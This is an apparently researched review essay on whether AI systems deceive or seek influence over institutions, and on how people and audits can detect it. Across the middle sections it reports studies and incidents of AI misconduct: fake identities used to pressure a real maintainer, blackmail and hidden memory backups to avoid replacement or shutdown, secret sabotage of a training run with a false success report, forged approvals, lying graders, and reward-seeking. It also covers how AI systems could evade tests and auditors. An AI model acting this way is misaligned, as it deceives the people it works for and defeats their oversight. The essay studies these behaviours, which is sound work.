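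Some of the increases are tiny. Qwen went from about 9 misleading sales pitches to 13, and the audience hardly preferred them. Its increase from 17 false social media posts to 49 is much harder to attribute to chance. The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average across models and training methods, but election disinformation didn't rise on average.

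Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference. People may prefer specific, lively writing, which gives a model more opportunities to get details wrong. It is similarly unclear from the persuasion experiments why the more persuasive models were less accurate.

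The simulated audience also saw only the finished texts, not their sources, so it could not reliably reward accuracy. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise made-up claims. A customer can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, for example, but voters rarely find out so clearly that a claim was false. OpenAI's training service refused El and Zou's election data, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

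### Siding with the grader

A model can learn to flatter without detecting that anyone is scoring it. It might also learn to predict what the grader will reward and produce that, which researchers call **reward-seeking**. Reward-seeking is hard to spot because a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to tell the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it thought the grader preferred, the model was following the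 grader's preference over the users'.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a training run without safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the snapshots differed much less.

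In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
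|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that honesty would score well nearly stopped it from lying. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for illustration, the model described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out. The early and late snapshots also differed greatly in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

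All of this comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could just mean that the documents hadn't worked properly. The result is still a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

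The size of the effect varies between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, this training increased the tilt towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

Variety in training may explain why a model would learn to think about graders instead of a separate trick for each task. If a model practices one kind of task for 10,000 rounds, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If developers spread those rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick has only 100 chances, while working out what the grader wants still has 10,000.

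Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that more varied training with the same computing power will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simplified model, in which reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Honesty also works across many tasks, but only if the graders reward it in nearly all of them.

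### From pleasing a grader to seeking influence

A model that breaks a promise in order to pass a coding test may have no goal beyond passing it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favours whatever patterns of thought lead to their own reinforcement. These patterns needn't form a long-term goal, and a "motivation" in this sense can be as small as a tendency to close every bracket. If the briefing system cared only about the score for today's page, it would have no reason to care whether the audit office still existed next year.

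Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second kind is much closer to the AI in Bostrom's covert phase, but their method can't tell the two apart. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

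A model would seek lasting influence over an institution only if its tasks were long enough for influence to be useful, its goal lasted beyond a single task, and it understood its own situation well enough to see how influence would help.

Longer tasks change which behaviour the loop rewards. If the deputy minister finds an argument for closing the audit office pushy, the briefing system might lose 2 points today. Once the office has closed, each later briefing might score 0.1 points more. A company that scores each briefing separately would train the system not to make the argument, but scoring the total over the next 50 briefings would reward it, because the system gains 5 points and loses 2. In practice, such a small, delayed effect might be lost among everything else that affects ratings. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) names reinforcement learning on longer tasks as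 a trend that could shape future models, but the experiments on o3 provide little evidence about what such training does.

The evidence that models have lasting goals, in the sense of plans that continue from one conversation to the next, is even weaker. Redwood's two models kept cheating after Højmark and colleagues had trained them on the invented documents, and o3's bias towards the grader appeared in several kinds of task, but these could be habits that recur in each conversation without any continuing plan.

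The evidence that models know something about their situation is much better. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two snapshots of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's studies of its models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its scores.

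Knowing that a grader exists is very different from knowing who controls a ministry's budget. Models probably know a good deal about ministries too, but these experiments didn't test whether they would use that knowledge to gain influence. Apollo Research considers it an open question whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default.

The gap is narrower when the grader belongs to the institution. If the briefing system learns from the deputy minister's ratings, pleasing its grader already means influencing an official. It could learn to leave out whatever annoys her without having any goal beyond the briefing it is writing.

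### Training for honesty

The same loop can also make models more honest. When the late o3 snapshot believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early snapshot did under either belief. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, and reported broad improvements on alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. The model also improved on subjects that the training hadn't covered, and it became harder to corrupt with instructions to play a bad character. The effects were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

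AI systems can now find some of these training methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and flattery. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method.

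This is good evidence that people can train against an inclination to deceive when they have a way to measure it. But training can discourage only the deception that the grader catches. In the ministry example, raters might learn to catch 95% of invented figures but only 10% of misleading omissions. If either kind of deception scores 8 when missed and 2 when caught, an invented figure would average 2.3 and a misleading omission 7.4, while the honest draft would still get 6. Training would nearly eliminate the lies but make misleading omissions more common, and a test that counted only false statements would show a large improvement.

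Reward-seeking makes such tests even less reliable, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues report that in earlier work, training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Another approach is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking the rules. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can have unwanted effects.

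*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing this kind of research could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor people notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. The risk is greatest where success is hard to judge. An agent can count the false statements in a thousand briefings, but someone has to check the original files, as the audit office does, to find the procurement error that a briefing left out.

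## What AI systems have done when deception would help them

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could break into computer networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, invented several people and used them to pressure a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test.

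### The fake accounts

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, Mythos 5 tried to complete its task by slipping malicious code into a developer's public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and maintainers decide which changes to accept. It researched the project's maintainers, created multiple fake identities, and used them to urge one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

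Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive people, or not to. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. But agents took unsanctioned actions even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

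The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so elaborate social deception occurred in far fewer than 21% of the Mythos 5 runs.

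Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had little warning from its own tests. Before releasing Mythos 5, it had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, which found four incidents and nothing else as severe. In those four, Claude models broke into real systems after being wrongly told that they had no internet access, which is different from deceiving people. The search doesn't imply that such conduct happens once in a hundred million runs, because only about 2% of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to get a closer look, and in most of the others the model probably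 had no real outsider to harm.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real

During the test, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas" that belonged to the exercise. If it believed the maintainer was a simulated character, its fake accounts would be more like a bluff in a war game than a fraud. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

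With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in each of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that this would harm a real person.

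Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers it treated the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted target, even though many human programmers use such assistants. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest confusion would probably produce some mistakes in the other direction.

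Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task. Their diagnosis relies heavily on what the model wrote, which may not reveal what caused its behaviour. The replays are stronger evidence for the narrower claim that what a model says about right and wrong when asked can be a poor guide to what it does while working.

### Newer models

The same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

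| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
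| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These percentages count only attacks and leave out the lies told along the way. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it met an obstacle.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also much more often raised the possibility that they were being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training.

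OpenAI's models got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly described its tool results as fabricated. It might have been more careful with real results.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision is some evidence that deception doesn't automatically fade as models improve. It does little to explain the deception, because that would require knowing what OpenAI had asked the model to do and how often it deceived.

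### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI broad permission to act on its owner's behalf. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

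This happened in ordinary use rather than in a test designed to provoke it. It was an attempt at pressure more than deception, since Shambaugh could see the agent's aim. But one incident can't show how often such agents retaliate, and an agent's behaviour depends partly on how its owner has set it up. The attack is therefore better evidence of what a deployed agent can do than of what its underlying model tends to do.

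Lynch and colleagues also wrote a simulated scenario based on the incident, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully. When the operator asked Gemini to wrap up its work, it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make copies. The operator told it to remove the backup. Gemini deleted the visible request, secretly saved another copy, and decided not to mention it. Nobody had suggested that Gemini back up its files, ask others to copy them, or hide a copy from the operator.

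### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In a fictional scenario that Anthropic tested in 2025, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic also tested 16 models that year and found, as quoted by Willison, that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar conduct when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. *Teaching Claude why*, a later summary by Anthropic, reports that Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials.

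The model came up with the threat itself, but the researchers had supplied the secret, the motive and a deadline of sorts, and had closed off the alternatives. Because the secret was true, the experiments show that models would use threats, one of the ordinary dishonest means of gaining influence, but not that they would lie.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), on Anthropic's follow-up research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught its Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely through chat, not tasks in which they could use tools such as email. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from human writing, including dramatic stories in which AIs often behave badly.

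Their experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a larger version, which added documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

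Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked as well with far less data.

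Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but that score can be misleading. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, also scored zero. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose to about 7%. The suppression could have had side effects, but the simplest explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

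### Lying at work

Lynch and colleagues' other simulations are closer to ordinary office work. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro was working on a fictional Google research project when its managers overruled its objection to a planned training run. Gemini secretly replaced a file so that the training would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked precise questions.

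In another simulation, a founder was closing a company and had paid himself $35,000 that investors didn't know about. He asked the AI to tidy the records, including the line that showed the payment. Here the deception was the user's idea, and the AI only had to go along with it. Each model went through each scenario 20 times:

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the training run (own idea) | Tampered with company records (user's idea) |
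|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

A model's willingness to help someone else deceive was evidently a poor predictor of whether it would deceive on its own initiative. DeepSeek V4, for example, altered the records every time but never secretly sabotaged the training. Many models interfered with the training run without permission but told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted those scenarios to particular models, so the figures can't show how common deception is in real offices or which model is the most honest overall.

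Not all the deception served the AI or its user. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for instance because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers told the judges how developers would use their answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers when "no" would train future models not to refuse | Wrong answers when "yes" would do so |
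|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

In some transcripts the judge wrote that "no" was correct and then lied, answering "yes" to protect the refusals. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong answers, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of.

In another simulation, Opus 4.5 worked through a human proxy. Playing an assistant at Anthropic, it found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate a model's safety. It raised this with management, who told it to drop the matter, and the simulation then blocked its attempt to email outside auditors. It turned to a hesitant junior employee, gave her documents, kept her informed of how outsiders were relying on the false claim, and helped her word a post that, at her request, would look like an innocent technical question. It also warned her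 that she could lose her job and said it wouldn't ask her to take the risk. Much of this was rational persuasion on behalf of a legitimate concern, but the post was meant to deceive.

### When AI agents deceive one another

In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances, at a high human level. It sometimes deceived its allies, even though Meta had tried to make it honest.

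*Inter-Agent Influence* measured how well current models influence one another in more realistic settings. In three of them, one agent asked another to approve something that broke the rules, such as code with a known weakness. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the second. The approval rate rose by 31 percentage points with deception, 19 with persuasion and 6 with coercion, compared with runs without that instruction. Part of each increase came from persistence, because only the agents told to exert influence could keep trying after a rejection.

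The deceiving agents had been told to deceive, so their success is evidence of capability. The persuasion runs are better evidence of propensity, because the researchers had forbidden the agents to make things up. But 57% of those runs contained at least one false claim, compared with 3.5% of the runs without an instruction to influence. Longer conversations give more chances for error, but not enough to explain this difference. If 3.5% of messages contained a false claim, about 13% of four-message conversations would contain at least one. Some of the false claims may have been mistakes rather than lies.

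In a fourth setting, two AI assistants negotiated a meeting time for the people they worked for. An assistant told to negotiate fairly got its preferred slot 2.7% of the time.

| Instruction | Got its preferred slot | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Deception worked best partly because it rarely made the other side walk away. The coercing agents had fewer turns than the others, which probably caused some of their failures. None of the agents had a reputation to protect in later negotiations, so they had less to lose from lying than an adviser who must deal with the same people again.

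Models also differed in how often they followed the researchers' instructions to coerce other agents. In approval runs with those instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly all of their runs. The threatened agents usually recognized the coercion, said so, and judged the request on its merits, but they were less likely to catch false claims.

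### Inclination, imitation, pressure or awareness of the test

This conduct has several possible explanations. The models may have a real inclination to deceive when it helps them, or they may be imitating stories about AIs. The test may have pushed them into deceiving, or they may have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. More than one of these explanations may be true, but they predict different results when researchers change one feature of a scenario at a time.

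The lack of an honest alternative explains most of the wrong answers in the labelling experiment, but not all of them. When the judges could decline to answer, wrong answers fell from 85.6% to 4.4% for Mythos Preview and from 74.4% to 16.7% for Opus 4.8. The remaining wrong answers suggest that pressure was not the only cause of the deception, as do the AISI runs in which agents overstepped despite having what they needed.

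Imitation is the best explanation for the blackmail results. An AI that had worked out that blackmail served its lasting goals would have no obvious reason to behave better because the scenario called it Claude, or because it had read stories about kind machines. Imitation is a less natural explanation for what Mythos 5 did, because it was working through a long technical task and its written reasoning kept returning to how to complete the task. Even a model that is only imitating a blackmailer can harm someone, because the emails it sends can be real.

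A model that thinks its targets are simulated may treat them worse than it would treat real people, while one that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better. Sonnet 4.5's rise from 0% to 7% is evidence that suspecting a test can improve behaviour. Thinking the targets are simulated doesn't explain the replays well, because Mythos 5 behaved the same when it had clear evidence that the maintainer was real. Among Gemini's sabotage runs, secret sabotage was about as common when it said it might be in a test (7 of 12) as when it didn't (4 of 8), though these numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Models can also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal traffic, so a model that misbehaves only when it thinks it is in a simulation could still harm real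 people.

The best evidence for a real inclination is that Opus 4.8's wrong answers nearly disappeared when the researchers reversed the consequences. The transcripts, the question and the correct answer stayed the same, so general confusion or a habit of saying "yes" can't explain the change. But the inclination was to protect refusals that the model approved of, and in the AISI incident it was apparently to complete a task. Neither is a general inclination to deceive people, and the large differences between models in the same scenario suggest that such inclinations depend heavily on training.

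### Finishing a task or seeking lasting influence

None of these cases shows an AI seeking lasting influence over an institution. Mythos 5 was trying to get a piece of data. It left messages and accounts that other agents later used, but those agents were working on the same challenge. MJ Rathbun was trying to get its code accepted. The blackmailing models and the Gemini agent that copied its memory were trying to avoid being replaced. Avoiding replacement would help with almost any longer-term plan, but nothing in these scenarios revealed one.

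The judges that gave false answers came closer to seeking influence over an institution, as did Gemini when it sabotaged the training run. Both were trying to change what a company's models would be like after the task was over. But they were responding to a decision that researchers had put in front of them, and they didn't try to gain a position from which they could influence later decisions.

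These tests would rarely have revealed a longer plan if a model had one. Most covered a single task, and the replays of the AISI incident stopped after 50 turns. An AI that planned to spend a year winning a ministry's trust would have looked helpful throughout. The lack of such plans in the transcripts is therefore better evidence of how models handle a single task than of what they would do in a permanent job.

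The closest parallel to the deputy minister's audit office is a run that Lynch and colleagues describe only briefly. Gemini was working as a security agent and read that an upcoming review might restrict its autonomy. Its manager, about to board a flight, told it to deploy whatever would make the company harder to attack. Gemini deployed procedures without authorisation and forged her name as the approver. After learning that it could lose access to the system for making unauthorised changes, it deleted files. Gemini was protecting power it already had from people who might take it away. However, this was a single simulated run, found by researchers who were searching for misbehaviour.

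## How well institutions can detect and resist AI influence

Mythos 5's fake accounts failed because one maintainer had to approve the code and refused. Gemini forged its manager's approval, apparently because the simulated company didn't require her to confirm it. Institutions have many such checks, and each stops some forms of influence but misses others.

### Human judgment

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. On this account, people can safely learn so much from one another only because they check what they hear.

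In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier says that listeners compare a claim with what they already believe and by default reject it if the two clash. A good argument can overcome this, and so can trust in the speaker, which depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and has anything to gain by hiding it. Tired or distracted people become harder to persuade. In the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but converted almost none of them.

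Mercier therefore doesn't worry much about AI persuasion, though he admits to knowing little about language models. He argues that there is already far more text than anyone will read, so another thousand articles would make little difference. The covert chatbot's tiny effect on its users' views fits this argument. But the deputy minister reads her AI's page every day, so it already has her attention. By Mercier's criteria, she should also believe it, because it is plausible that an audit office is slow and expensive, the AI has been right all year, and it seems to have nothing to gain.

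Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* describes people as discriminating listeners but questions whether this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Experiments partly support that doubt. People who talked to debaters, canvassers and AI systems could barely tell whose claims were false. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of shoppers chose a sponsored product when a chatbot had instructions to promote it, compared with 22.4% when a traditional search page displayed it prominently. Most didn't notice the chatbot's influence.

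Mercier agrees that if people had no sources left to trust, they would mostly stop changing their minds. That would protect a ministry from an AI pushing for something new. It would help less against an AI that already wrote all the ministry's briefings, because officials would also ignore auditors who warned them about it.

### Warnings and labels

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the study, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a campaign's chatbot. Nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without a label, and adding a prominent "AI-generated" label made no meaningful difference to the chatbot's persuasiveness. When participants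 also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, its effect fell by half, from about 13 points to 6.3.

Labels on written messages don't help much either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that people believed the labels but changed their minds just as much as they did without them. Labels work better on pictures, probably because a generated picture is no evidence that an event took place, whereas an argument can be good whoever wrote it. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in a picture's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

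Brief warnings and lessons can help people resist AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences explaining that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, these warnings reduced the AI's effect on people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%). Adding which side the AI would argue for made no further detectable difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a model in training, which made them less likely to give in to a persuasive AI.

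Halving an AI's effect doesn't always change the decision. Suppose a deputy minister will close the audit office if her support for closing it passes 50 out of 100, and her AI's page normally raises her support by 14 points. If she starts at 40, the page takes her to 54 and she closes the office. A warning that halves the effect leaves her at 47, and she keeps it open. If she starts at 45, she reaches 52 even with the warning and still closes it.

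Warnings seem to work less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but didn't reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to make amends. The deputy minister might likewise know that her AI flatters her and still be influenced when it calls her decisive.

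Warnings can also make people reject accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue against common economic misconceptions. When they told people beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its persuasive effect fell by 28%, although it was arguing for what most economists believe. These people wrote more and argued back harder, rather than disengaging. An AI that wanted officials to ignore auditors could similarly suggest that the auditors were biased.

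People can get more detailed help during a conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that points out manipulative tactics and the hidden incentives behind them. Among 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, those with this help moved 78% less towards that objective. In earlier trials, users read the short tags under each message but mostly ignored a panel with a full list of tactics. Busy officials would probably mostly ignore a long report on their AI's behaviour too.

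The researchers in these experiments knew what the AI was trying to do because they had given it instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure is only as reliable as what the organisation running the chatbot reports. The company behind the deputy minister's briefing system could honestly disclose that it had trained the system to write good briefings, because it believes this. Orchinik and Rand's general warning avoids this problem, but its effect might wear off if the deputy minister saw it above dozens of briefings every week.

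### A shared reputation

Mercier argues that trust in information depends mainly on reputation, so somebody has to vouch for a claim and suffer if it turns out to be false. Copies of an AI model share a name, so a lie told by one copy could discredit all of them. Suppose 2,000 offices use the same model, and each copy tells one lie that has a 0.1% chance of being discovered. The chance that at least one copy gets caught is about 86% (1 − 0.999^2000), compared with 0.1% for a human adviser who tells one such lie.

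This deters the copies only if they care about one another's positions. A copy that wants only a high rating for today's page has no reason to care. Copies that share a long-term goal have a strong reason to, so we should expect them to lie only when the gain is worth risking all their positions at once.

The risk also depends on whether customers would leave. Grok's unprompted claims about South Africa in May 2025 publicly embarrassed its maker, xAI, but the Pentagon later added Grok to the platform its staff use. OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and ChatGPT remained one of the world's most popular products. Both cases suggest that customers will forgive a useful system if its developer says it has fixed the problem, though neither involved a proven lie by an AI with its own aims, which might alarm customers more.

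Dependence makes forgiveness more likely. In the earlier formula, an AI whose honest work was worth 60, and which would gain 100 from successful deception and keep nothing if caught, needed a better than 60% chance of success. Suppose the ministry depends on the AI so heavily that it would keep using it after a scandal, under closer supervision, which is worth 40 to the AI. The threshold is then

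(60 − 40) / (100 − 40) ≈ 33%

so the AI has reason to take much worse odds. To make the loss of its reputation a real threat, the ministry would have to keep a second supplier, or enough staff to write the briefings themselves. It would be paying for capacity that looked wasteful in every year without a scandal.

### Outside audits

An AI's attempts to persuade have to appear in what it writes, even if it hides its aim. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors can therefore send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political. Some of their users noticed a bias even without making this comparison.

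People noticed the steering in Grok's answers without an audit, because its claims appeared in public and many people could compare what they had received. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, so the episode is evidence about how quickly people notice clumsy steering, whoever is responsible. It is weak evidence about how quickly they would notice an AI that chose carefully when to steer them.

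Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot, which brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, would have been harder to catch. Any single mention would look innocent, since people discuss basic income when they talk about jobs. An auditor would have to compare the chatbot with a normal version. If the normal version brought up the subject in 1% of conversations, the auditor would need about 600 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A testing organisation could easily run this test if it knew which subject to look for.

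Rare manipulation is impractical to find by reading a random sample of conversations. If an AI manipulates people in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor has to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If the AI does it only when a particular official asks about a particular office, an auditor who asks as an ordinary member of the public will never see it. A briefing that omits a procurement error may also look fair on its own. To find the omission, somebody has to compare the briefing with the original files, which outsiders usually can't see.

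Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so an AI might behave well whenever it recognises an auditor. Reviewing briefings that officials have already received avoids this problem, because the AI can no longer change them. These reviews require auditors inside the ministry who have the right to read confidential papers, like those in the office that the deputy minister is considering closing.

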